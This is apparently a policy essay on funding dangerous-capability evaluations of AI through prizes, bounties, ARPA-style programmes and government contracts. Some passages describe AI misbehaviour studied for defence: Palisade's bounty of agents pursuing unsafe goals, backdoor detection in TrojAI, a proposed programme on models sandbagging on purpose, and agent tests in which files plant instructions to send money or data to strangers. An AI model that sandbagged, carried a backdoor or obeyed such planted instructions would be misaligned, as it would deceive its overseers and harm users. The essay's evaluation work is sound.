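Large prizes became popular long before there was much evidence that they work. In a list of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each, compiled by the consultancy McKinsey, inducement prizes accounted for 3% of the money before 1991 and 78% from 1991 to 2007. Yet Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study, on farm machinery, that made a credible attempt to measure how inducement prizes affect the amount of innovation.

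Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) used records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions between 1839 and 1939, which cover nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries. They related the awards to later patents with a regression model suited to counts. In one version of the model, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents. The reviewers trust the direction of this effect more than its size, and they doubt that it generalizes well to modern prizes for other technologies.

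Sigurdson (2021) studied the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He tracked more than 1,600 scientists before and after the race, comparing those who took part with similar scientists who didn't. Over the next ten years, taking part raised the number of different people a scientist published with each year by 31%. Participants also worked more with people from other disciplines. Sigurdson found signs that the prize also influenced the direction of research by helping people discover breakthrough ideas.

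Bringing collaborators together could be one of the more useful effects of a prize for AI evaluation, because an uplift trial needs machine learning researchers, biologists and statisticians who may never have met. The reviewers point out, though, that more co-authors don't necessarily mean better research. A prize presumably encourages this kind of collaboration only if no single discipline can manage the task. A contest for question sets would give a computer science group little reason to look for a biologist.

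The evidence is strongest for recognition prizes. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) covers nearly all recognised scientific prizes and over 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. Its data include 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The study matched each prizewinning topic with similar topics that had won nothing. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and received 33% more citations than the matched topics. They also attracted 37% more newcomers and kept 55% more of the scientists already working on them. Extra funding did not account for the growth.

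Prize committees may choose topics that are already taking off. Matching can't rule this out, because specialists on a committee may know about an unpublished result or a new instrument that will soon make a topic popular. Jin and colleagues also found faster growth after prizes for recent research, perhaps because prompt prizes help scientists find opportunities, or because committees that reward recent work tend to follow fashion. The differences are so large that the prizes probably caused some of the growth, but the 40% is best read as an upper estimate.

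Even if the whole effect is real, it measures only how much work is done on a topic. A prize that brings 40% more papers about AI benchmarks would make the existing problem worse, while one for studies that check benchmarks against real-world performance might do a lot of good. Prizes may also hurt other scientists. Another study in the review found that scientists working close to a prizewinner lost attention, and that the prizewinner's gains made up for this only in neglected fields.

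Sponsors also like prizes because entrants spend their own money. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew at least $100 million of investment. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that the average large inducement prize attracts two to ten times its value, although they did not check the underlying figures and suspect that researchers neglect failed prizes. The ratio would probably be lower in AI evaluation because many likely entrants depend on grants from the same few foundations that would sponsor the prize. Part of the money it attracted would therefore be the sponsors' own.

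The size of the reward seems to matter less than its prestige. Several studies in the review found that medals motivated people more than cash did, although Jin and colleagues found more growth where a prize came with money. Prestige is also expensive. Jim English, who wrote a book about cultural prizes, told McKinsey that a $50,000 prize could cost as much as $500,000 a year to run, including publicity and administration.

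### The British bounty

In the winter of 2024–25, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a bounty that began by screening designs. The institute wanted tests of what models can do on their own, such as spreading copies of themselves across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolding, the tools and prompts that help a model complete a long task.

Applicants for the AI Security Institute's bounty sent in a design, which a member of its technical staff reviewed. The institute said applicants whose evaluation designs passed would get £2,000 for computing and agree a timetable, then build the test with regular feedback. It would pay the full bounty only for finished work that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. That implies about 30 to 75 hours of work, if the lower rate goes with the lower total and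 the higher rate with the higher total.

The £2,000 matters because agent tests cost money to run, and an unsuccessful entrant would otherwise lose that money as well as their time. The institute also promised to tell people as early as it could how likely they were to win the full payment, and offered to introduce applicants with similar ideas to each other. These terms shift risk from the entrant to the sponsor, and by the second stage the bounty looked a lot like a contract with a quality check at the end.

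After receiving more interest than it expected, the institute extended the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December. It planned to finish its feedback by 19 January and accept finished work until 15 March. A team that received feedback on 19 January had eight weeks to build its test, which is enough time for an agent task but far too little for an uplift trial.

The institute does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell how many designs passed, what it paid or whether it used any of the tests on a new model. It has good reason to keep the tasks secret, but it could publish the number of applicants and awards without revealing the tasks, and future entrants could then estimate their chances. In 2025 the institute also advertised a contract for overlapping work, titled *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

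### METR's price per hour

METR, which advised the institute on its bounty, was already running its own. It invited people to submit ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks for testing autonomous agents. METR said each task should take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some would take more than 20. Testers also had to be confident that a failure reflected the agent's ability rather than a bug.

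The British institute based its payments largely on the time people spent building a test. METR instead paid at least $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task. A ten-hour task was therefore worth about $3,000, however long it took to write. An author who spent 40 hours building and checking it would earn $75 an hour, before allowing for the chance of rejection.

This rule rewards long tasks, which METR wanted because they reveal more about an agent. It also rewards padding, which METR anticipated in its conditions. Time spent waiting for a computer did not count, and METR could pay a reduced rate for repeated steps or steps without evidence that they worked. METR made the final estimate of a task's length itself, from trial runs, and could increase the payment by up to 50% for tasks that were unusual, easy to run and relevant to a real threat.

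Authors had to keep their tasks off the public web and away from any AI assistant that might train on them. This protected the tests, but authors gave up the publication that academics usually get from a benchmark. METR thanked them in its task repository, which was a modest substitute, so cash had to be a larger part of the incentive.

METR had paid out over $100,000 by the time its bounty stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024. If spent entirely on finished tasks at the basic rate, $100,000 would have bought about 330 hours of tasks, or roughly seventeen 20-hour tasks. According to Open Philanthropy, British and American government testers used METR's tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but Open Philanthropy does not separate bounty tasks from those METR got in other ways.

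METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for the pause, but it invites people who still want to build tasks to do so as contractors. One plausible explanation is that checking strangers' work took too much staff time, and METR preferred to hire the people who had proved good at building tasks. METR had advertised the bounty partly as a way to find recruits and offered to fast-track promising authors through its hiring process. A bounty that helps a sponsor find good recruits can be worth its cost even if the sponsor uses few of the tasks.

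### Rewards for finished benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, held a larger contest called SafeBench with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It opened in March 2024 and offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for benchmarks that help assess or reduce risks from AI. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions. On average, a submission had about an 8% chance of winning a prize and an expected payout of about $2,500, which is less than most teams would need to build a good benchmark.

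Most teams in the Center for AI Safety's contest probably didn't build their benchmarks for it. The rules allowed any benchmark released after the opening date, so a team could submit a paper it was going to write anyway. AgentDojo, which tests how well agents resist attacks hidden in the data they handle, won a first prize in April 2025. Invariant Labs, which developed it with ETH Zurich, had already released it and presented it at a leading conference in 2024. Cybench, another first-prize winner, had come out of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals.

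SafeBench was therefore set up as an inducement prize but worked mostly as a recognition prize. If Jin and colleagues' findings apply here, it may still have drawn people to the winners' topics. But it would be wrong to count Cybench as a product of both the grant and the prize.

The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score. They also favoured large datasets when choosing the first-prize winners, although Cybench has only 40 tasks. None of these criteria requires evidence that scores track real-world ability. Open Philanthropy's call had put that link to real-world ability ahead of size and easy scoring.

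Only three of the eight winners directly test dangerous capabilities: Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit 40 critical flaws from a public database of real software vulnerabilities, which is closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag exercise is. In BioLP-bench, models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols. About a year after Cybench won its award, it was too easy for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it.

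A much smaller contest shows that a little prize money can attract many entries. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a five-week contest in which Palisade Research collected examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Palisade received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, or 3%. One winner got $1,000, three got $500 each and five got $250 each. The prizes totaled $3,750, or about $13 per submission, so someone who spent five hours on an entry could expect to earn roughly $2.50 an hour.

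Palisade kept the judging manageable by automating the first stages. Entrants packaged each example in a standard format, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 ran it, and a language model searched the logs for real misbehaviour before people picked the winners. A sponsor of dangerous capability tests could use similar software to weed out tasks that crash or score wrongly, though people would still need to judge whether a task measures anything important.

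The first of Palisade's eight criteria was "viral potential". Others covered novelty, plausibility and whether an example could be explained in two or three sentences. These criteria suit a contest meant to raise public awareness. Such a contest would be a bad way to measure how often agents misbehave, because entrants could keep adjusting a prompt until the agent did something alarming. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that provoking misbehaviour in this way differs from finding it when nobody was trying to provoke it.

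### A prize for inspecting a rival

The non-profit SFC's October 2026 prize rewards something closer to an inspection than a benchmark. It covers dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as a leak from the laboratory or data escaping from a sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing. The inspections are meant to be "independently supervised and peer-assisted", or ISPA.

Yang explains that each inspection involves three organisations. A non-governmental body with experience of auditing AI starts the inspection and takes main responsibility for it, acting in the public interest. It hires a rival AI laboratory as a contractor to provide extra experts, computing and AI systems. The laboratory under inspection agrees to take part to improve its safety and earn trust. If two laboratories inspect each other, each inspection needs its own three roles.

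Beyond the guaranteed $5 million, Jaan Tallinn will add $1 for every $2 that other funders give, up to another $5 million. If they contribute $10 million, the total reaches the advertised maximum of $20 million.

A rival laboratory is an appealing inspector because it has skills and computing power that few non-profits can match, and it has probably struggled with the same security problems. But it is also a competitor, so the inspected company will want to hide its trade secrets. Two companies that inspect each other may also both prefer to go easy on each other, so the supervisor's independence matters a great deal.

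By the usual rules of thumb, this is an awkward subject for a prize. Only a handful of companies can act as the rival, so the sponsor doesn't get the benefits of having many entrants. Anyone can check whether an inspection took place, but it is much harder to tell whether it was thorough, so a prize for completed inspections would reward the quickest one that qualified. The supervisor could test thoroughness by having a few trusted employees plant known weaknesses. If the inspectors found seven out of ten planted weaknesses and 14 real ones, there would probably be about 20 real ones in all, provided that the planted ones were about as hard to find as the real ones.

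The prize money is also unlikely to sway companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. The prestige of passing a tough inspection might sway them, which would fit Kudymowa and colleagues' findings on medals. The companies may soon have to open up to outsiders anyway. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, leading American AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If they do, the prize will add most where it gets a rival's engineers to join the auditors.

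## Managed programmes and who chooses the projects

The director of a managed programme can visit the teams, revise the targets and stop funding work that isn't making progress, whereas a prize sponsor sets its goal at the start and waits for entries. DARPA made this way of funding famous, and the US government has since copied it for energy and intelligence research. It relies heavily on one person's judgement, so a funder needs to know whether individuals choose projects any better than panels do.

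### How an ARPA programme runs

The best-documented example is ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, reconstructed its procedure from internal records and interviews with nine current and former staff.

ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. They can't make a career at the agency, so they have little to gain from a record of safe choices. Each director picks a problem and sets a measurable target. An early $35 million programme on batteries for electric cars aimed for a complete battery system costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical one cost $800 to $1,200.

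Applicants first send a short concept paper. Those whose papers impress the agency write a full proposal with milestones, a timeline and a budget. Outside experts score the proposals, and applicants can reply to the reviews. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

The director doesn't have to follow the scores, and usually wants several teams trying different routes to the same target. The battery programme funded ten teams, some working on new electrode materials and others on manufacturing methods or batteries without lithium.

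The agency then negotiates milestones with each team, and the director follows the work closely. Teams that make progress can get more time or money, and the director can end a project that keeps missing its milestones. Plans change a good deal. In the 165 completed projects Goldstein and Kearney studied, the average length grew from 2.2 years to 2.7 and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

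A director could run a programme on AI evaluation in much the same way. The target might be to predict the result of a laboratory uplift trial to within ten percentage points, at a tenth of the trial's cost. One team could try short bench exercises, another a statistical model based on question sets, and a third a simulated laboratory. All three would have to forecast the result of the same real trial before it finished, and the director would drop any method that did no better than guessing. On ordinary project grants, each team could publish its method without making that comparison.

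Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the ARPA model depends on flexible administration and on directors with the authority to design programmes and to select and manage projects. They think it suits technology that serves a definite mission, is still relatively unexplored and has much room to improve, in fields where good ideas have trouble reaching a market.

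Dangerous capability evaluation fits most of that description. Governments have an obvious use for better tests, the methods are immature, and few companies are eager to buy a test that might delay their next product. The main difficulty is setting a target, because there is no agreed unit for how much a model helps an attacker, as there is for a battery's cost per kilowatt-hour. Good directors may also be hard to recruit, because they could earn far more at an AI developer. A three-year term is long in this field, so a director would probably have to rewrite the targets at least once.

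### What directors do with their freedom

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't require its directors to follow them. This let Goldstein and Kearney compare the directors' choices with those a panel would have made by ranking the scores. Their study covered 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, of which directors chose 31%. Each proposal usually had two to four reviewers, who scored it out of five for impact, technical merit, qualifications and management.

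If a director funded nine proposals, Goldstein and Kearney set the cutoff just below the nine with the highest average reviewer scores. Of the 165 completed projects, 55% had scored below the cutoff and would not have been funded under a simple ranking. Choosing at random would have put about 69% below it, so the directors were giving the reviewers' scores some weight. Each extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points.

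Directors also favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. A proposal with scores of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 was about 14 percentage points more likely to get funding than one with three scores of 3.5, although the averages were the same. High scores seem to have mattered more than disagreement itself. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for a proposal's highest score, its lowest score made no clear difference.

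Some directors said they ignored the numbers and read the comments. Goldstein and Kearney counted 15 adjectives in the reviews, and only "creative" predicted funding beyond what the average score did. A proposal's chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher if one in three of its reviewers used the word. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, so it can explain very few of the decisions.

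The directors' unconventional choices did about as well as the others in the short run. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had produced a paper, a patent application or some commercial progress, such as private investment. Three-quarters had produced at least one. Projects from below the line were about 4 percentage points more likely to have done so, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the study can rule out a large loss but not a moderate one. Projects that at least one reviewer had marked down heavily were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but the study made 15 such comparisons, and one result like this could easily be due to chance.

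The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what would have become of the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. The study shows that directors' bold picks kept pace with their conventional ones. It can't show that directors beat a panel. The outcomes are also early ones for an agency whose purpose is to transform the energy system over decades. (Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

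An evaluation programme would be able to judge its results sooner, because a test of a frontier model either becomes useful within a year or two or never does. But it would have to measure success by use in real testing instead of patents.

### How much a panel's scores predict

The case for giving one person this much power is stronger if panels are bad at choosing projects. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) gathers the evidence on panels, most of it from medicine and biology.

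Lauer and colleagues looked at 6,873 grants that the heart institute at the US NIH had funded over thirty years. They checked whether panel rankings separated the grants that later produced a paper in the top tenth by citations from those that didn't. The rankings had an "area under the curve" of 0.52, which means that if you picked one grant of each kind at random, the more successful one would have had the better ranking 52% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss. A study at a biology funder did find a moderate correlation between scores and later citations. A review of 105 studies concluded that peer review of grants is at best a weak predictor, and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work.

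Who wins a grant also depends heavily on which reviewers happen to sit on the panel. Graves and colleagues simulated an Australian grant competition with different sets of reviewers. Of the 620 applications that had won grants, 59% would have lost in some of the simulations. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications won every time.

Discussion doesn't reliably make panels agree more. In a Finnish study, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after meeting agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In another study, the average of several reviews predicted a funding board's decision much better than a single review did, but using more than four added little.

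These results make panels look worse than they are, because researchers can usually follow only the projects that were funded. A panel might be very good at rejecting hopeless proposals and still be unable to rank the good ones. There is some evidence on proposals below the cut-off, because the 2009 stimulus law gave the heart institute extra money and it funded 165 grants that would normally have been rejected. Per million dollars spent, their citation impact was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the cut-off.

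A funder can probably trust a panel to reject bad proposals, but shouldn't read much into small differences in score near the cut-off. Some funders now choose among proposals in that range by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council holds a ballot among applications that have passed peer review, and applicants to the scheme favour this by roughly two to one. A lottery avoids arguments over tiny differences in score, and it also serves as the kind of randomised trial that Azoulay and Li suggest.

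### One enthusiast against the average

Another remedy is to give each reviewer a "golden ticket", a single vote that can get a proposal funded even if every other reviewer objects. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation wants to try them in its 2027 budget year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended them to the White House, along with more power for programme officers. It admits, though, that there is better evidence about the problems of American science than about the solutions.

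Supporters of golden tickets argue that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals nobody objects to and can bury something that only one enthusiastic reviewer noticed. But that reviewer may also be wrong. If each score is the proposal's true quality plus random error, the reviewer whose score is furthest above the rest quite likely has the largest error.

Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Wang supposed that the conference could have accepted 10% more papers each year, and filled the extra places using several rules. One rule ranked the rejected papers by average score. Another, meant to imitate a golden ticket, selected papers with a large gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for average score and number of reviewers. Wang then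 compared how often other researchers had cited each group of papers over about two years.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Average citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | +4.1 to +8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points | +3.6 to +8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 points | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 points | −3.6 to +1.0 |

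Ranking papers by average score did 7.75 percentile points better than ranking them by a lone enthusiast. Ranking by the highest single score also did well, but that advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average, because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too.

Wang treats two rules as equivalent if they differ by less than five points, and by that standard following the enthusiast was no better than drawing lots. With half as many places, the result was too uncertain to show equivalence. Wang also chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, and could not verify citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. However, in a separate comparison of 698 pairs of papers with identical averages, those with at least one score good enough for acceptance also did no better than those without.

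No reviewer in this study held a real golden ticket. A reviewer with only one might use it more carefully than they give high scores, and might know things the score doesn't show. Golden tickets are also supposed to help find rare breakthroughs, which an average can miss. Citations are a poor guide in AI evaluation, where a paper showing that a popular benchmark is invalid might deserve the extra place more than another benchmark, but get fewer citations.

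The ARPA-E study found that directors liked proposals with a champion. This need not contradict Wang's result, because the directors also read the proposals, questioned the applicants and could step in later if a project went wrong. A champion's high score may only have prompted them to take a second look. Together, the two studies give little reason to believe that a champion's score is worth much by itself. The better argument for a strong director is the work they do before and after choosing projects: setting a target that matters, giving rival teams the same test and ending failing projects early.

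### When the best reviewers are also applicants

All these methods assume that the funder can find competent judges who don't want the money themselves, which is difficult in a small field. Suppose 60 people understand agent evaluations well enough to review a proposal, and 45 of them apply for grants in teams of three. That leaves 15 possible reviewers, and most of them will have friends or former colleagues among the applicants.

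Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks shows how tightly knit the field was. Open Philanthropy cited METR's tasks as an example of eligible work and pointed applicants to METR's free resources. It disclosed in a footnote that METR had begun as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded and formerly ran, and that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who led the call. Christiano, Beth Barnes (the founder of METR) and Percy Liang of Stanford University were among the outside experts who commented on a draft. Liang later co-authored Cybench, one of the benchmarks that came out of the call.

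None of this is evidence of favouritism. In 2023 a funder that wanted good advice on agent benchmarks had few other people to ask, and Open Philanthropy published the relationship and the names. But disclosure only tells applicants that a conflict exists, and someone still has to decide which projects to fund.

ARPA-E's rule is that when a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles the review and manages the project if it is funded. A foundation can copy this rule only if it employs at least two people who know the subject and don't share the same ties. Most Coefficient Giving grants now need only one approver besides the investigator, which leaves fewer chances to catch a problem.

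Golden tickets, which let one reviewer fund a proposal over the others' objections, look particularly risky here. A lone reviewer's enthusiasm might reflect unusual insight in a field of thousands, but in a field of sixty the reviewer might simply work with the applicant. The ticket would then overrule the people best placed to object.

Some funders ask applicants to review each other's proposals, a method the British government's metascience unit has been studying. It guarantees reviewers who know the field, but each of them gains by marking down a rival. A funder could reduce that temptation by splitting its money into two pots, say for hacking and biology, and having applicants to each pot review proposals to the other.

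Outsiders may be the best reviewers for an evaluation funder. A statistician who designs clinical trials, a specialist in educational testing and a professional penetration tester could all judge whether a proposed test will measure what it claims to, and none of them is likely to want the grant. They would know less about which threats matter most, so the funder's own staff would have to decide that when writing the call for proposals. The funder could then average about four reviewers' scores for each proposal, fund the clearly strongest proposals and draw lots among those near the cut-off.

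### Shared tests for speech and search

Managed programmes also established the practice of measuring progress in AI with benchmarks. Koch and Peterson (2024) recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that, until the 1980s, the field had generous government money, many rival theories and no agreed way of telling which was right. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember "patient money" from DARPA that came with no required deliverables, and small "toy" demonstrations in place of results. Funders lost interest when the theories did not produce the promised results.

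DARPA responded in the late 1980s by adopting the common task framework, to which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces modern benchmarking. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes its three parts: public training data shared by all competitors, a common prediction task, and a neutral referee to score the entries. Fred Jelinek of IBM did much to promote this kind of contest. Liberman's obituary, *Fred Jelinek* (2010), ranked that influence above Jelinek's own technical work on speech recognition and translation.

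The method sped up speech recognition research because teams no longer had to wait for an occasional formal evaluation. They could change a program, see whether the score rose and try again the same day. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), clear goals and ready-made tasks also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

Text search is the best-measured case. In 1990 DARPA asked NIST for a large collection of documents on which to test search programs. Donna Harman, who built it, suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. The first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, followed in 1992. Its collection held about 750,000 documents, about sixty times as many as the largest collection in common use before it. NIST also supplied a set of queries and human judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. These were the expensive part, and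 no single university would have paid for them.

Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, describe one team that ran each year's version of its system on the original 1992 collection and found that results had improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year. The consultants also surveyed researchers about TREC's value to them and estimated that every dollar invested had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits, a figure NIST often quotes. NIST commissioned the study, and people may overvalue a resource they use for free, but the estimate also leaves out the benefits to everyone who has since used a better search engine.

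It was also cheap. American public funding for text search research came to about $29 million over two decades, according to Link, Rowe and Wood (2011). Open Philanthropy spent nearly as much on its 2023 benchmark call alone.

TREC eventually fell behind. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited it with reviving research on search. But he told the consultants it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, when search companies had far larger collections than TREC could offer. Public evaluators of AI face a similar problem today, since developers have more computing power and earlier access to the newest models.

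### What the scores left out

DARPA became stricter over time. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* recalled that the agency used to fund crazy ideas that might be breakthroughs. Under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, the message was "show me the metrics".

Koch and Peterson argue that this way of working narrowed the whole field. Peer reviewers weigh many qualities of a method, such as its accuracy, simplicity, running cost and explainability, while a benchmark measures only one, usually accuracy. When large datasets and powerful chips arrived in the 2010s, deep learning benefited most, because its accuracy rises fairly reliably with more data and computing. Other approaches faded, even where they were easier to interpret or used less energy. Large technology companies could afford the most data and computing, so they gradually replaced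 government as the main outside influence on research.

Individual researchers had little reason to resist. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who write that if only a record score gets a paper into a top journal or conference, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Researchers were chasing benchmarks in this way several decades before anyone applied the practice to dangerous capabilities.

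Yet Koch and Peterson also concede that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it gave up its independence and accepted outside goals. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test data that statisticians would have locked away on the internet for everyone to use, and the method still worked.

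It is also hard to tell how much of the narrowing the benchmarks caused. Deep learning might have pushed out its rivals under any system of evaluation because it could do things that people wanted. And a shared test doesn't have to be shallow. IFP points to CASP, an NIH-funded competition in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. It became the standard by which biologists judged AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning system. Laboratories can measure these shapes, so a high CASP score was good evidence of the ability biologists cared about.

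Dangerous capability tests usually lack a check like that. They also give developers a target. This was useful to DARPA when it wanted better speech recognition, but nobody wants developers to compete at making models more helpful to bioterrorists.

A funder can avoid this by scoring the tests rather than the models. In the forecasting programme sketched above, teams would compete to predict the result of a real trial, and a team could win by showing that a model is less dangerous than it looks. The director would also have to score cost and breadth, because even an accurate method is no use if it costs as much as the trial or works on only one developer's models.

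### Managed programmes for AI assurance

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, has already run a programme much like this. TrojAI, which began in 2019, dealt with backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Research teams wrote software to detect backdoors, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen. The organisers knew which models had backdoors because they had inserted them, so they could score every detector objectively.

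The same design would suit research on sandbagging. A programme director could have some models trained to fail hacking tasks on purpose, mix them with models that are simply bad at hacking, and ask several teams to tell them apart. Milestones would be easy to set. Teams might have to identify 60% of the sandbagging models in the first year and 80% in the second, while wrongly flagging no more than one in twenty of the other models. However, a model trained to sandbag may behave differently from one that learns to do so by itself, so success would be encouraging but not conclusive.

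Other agencies have funded mathematical assurance. Britain's ARIA, which also gives its programme directors wide freedom, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees like those engineers expect for passenger aircraft. DARPA's AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will succeed or fail. Both are the ambitious, uncertain research that the ARPA model exists to fund. Neither was designed to find out whether today's models could help someone make a weapon, and a proof about a well-defined system would not show what a determined amateur could do with a chatbot.

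### A joint test of AI agents

Governments have also tried to improve evaluation methods by running the same tests together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third such exercise by an international network of AI institutes. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Singapore led tests of whether agents commit fraud or leak private information, and the UK led tests of hacking. They ran the exercise more to learn how to test agents than to produce scores.

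The fraud and leakage tests used two agents, one built on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open one. The institutes took most of their 158 tasks from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. In some tasks, a user asked for something criminal. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the risk was accidental, such as when a user asked the agent to post tweets and one of them contained a password. The institutes prepared the tasks in English and eight other languages, including French and Telugu.

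Much of the effort went into details that a published score would not show. Several benchmarks had been written for chatbots, so the testers had to turn questions about how to do something into instructions to do it, and add tools for the agent to use. The tools were simulated, which made the tests less realistic but prevented agents from doing real harm. Some of the original benchmarks had used a language model to generate the tools' replies, but the institutes wrote fixed replies by hand. Otherwise, an agent might have scored worse in Korean only because the simulated bank had replied differently. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because programmers in different countries don't all translate the same parts of their code.

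The testers also had to decide what counts as safe. An agent that refuses everything will never commit fraud, but it is useless, so refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, as did carrying out part of a crime. If a technical fault made an attempt impossible to judge, the annotators marked it as not applicable, but it still counted in the total for the pass rate. If an agent passes 72 tasks out of 100 and ten others break down, its pass rate is 72%, although it behaved safely in 80% of the tasks that anyone could judge. An unreliable agent can therefore look more dangerous than it is, and a comparison between languages will mislead if the software crashes more often in one of them.

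People checked all these attempts, but that is too slow for routine testing, so the exercise also examined whether language models could do the marking. It used two model judges instead of the previous exercise's one, to give a more reliable picture of how well models mark. The institutes measured how often each judge disagreed with the human annotators about whether an agent had passed. This measure misses disagreements about how an agent failed. For example, if an annotator marks a fraud as completed and the judge model labels it as only started, both labels count as failures, so the measure records no disagreement.

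The annotators could also see the judges' verdicts while making their own. This could have influenced them to agree, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher than the measured one. A future exercise could easily check this by hiding the verdicts from half of the annotators.

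## Government contracts for evaluations

The institutes in the joint exercise prepared the tests themselves. Governments also buy tests from outside suppliers under research contracts. A contract can work well for a regulator that needs a secret test by a fixed date, but the regulator has to describe the work before it starts.

### From specification to renewal

Suppose a government wants 200 secret questions to test whether models can help an amateur rescue a failing virus culture. Its officials may first ask suppliers what they can offer. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes one such enquiry, in which NIST asked whether companies could host open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for government evaluators. The officials then write a specification, which, according to the EU food safety agency's *Guidance for tenderers*,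 describes the service, the timetable and how the buyer will evaluate offers.

Officials score the bids that suppliers submit. When the AI Security Institute chose a partner for research on hacking and autonomous AI, it gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20%, and social value, meaning wider benefits such as jobs and training, 10%. Suppose one team scores 90 out of 100 for quality and asks for £2.5 million, while another scores 75 and asks for £2 million. Under a common formula, the cheaper team gets all 20 marks for price and the other gets 16, because its bid is 25% higher. Before social value is counted, the better team has 63 + 16 = 79 marks and the cheaper one has 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. Weights like these allow a better team to win at a higher price. But officials judge quality largely from the written bid, which favours organisations with practice at writing them.

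The winning supplier agrees to a list of deliverables, such as a pilot set of questions by March and the full set by June, and officials check each one before paying. If they check only that there are 200 questions and that two experts have approved them, they encourage shallow work. On a fixed price of £400,000, a supplier keeps £100,000 if it spends £300,000 on a valid test, but £250,000 if it spends £150,000 on a passable one.

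The contract also settles who owns the questions, code and data, and whether the supplier may publish anything. When it ends, the buyer can hold a new competition or rehire the same supplier, which is tempting if work is under way. In June 2026, DSIT, the British science department that houses the AI Security Institute, gave the security firm Avella a short contract to continue its work there, saying the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). That contract covers security and programme support, but a buyer faces the same pressure to rehire a supplier that is halfway through a series of tests.

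### What secrecy and deadlines cost

An academic who writes a benchmark on a grant usually wants to publish it, and developers can then train on it. A government that buys the questions can keep them secret. It can also require delivery by a set date, which matters when a law gives a regulator new duties on a particular day.

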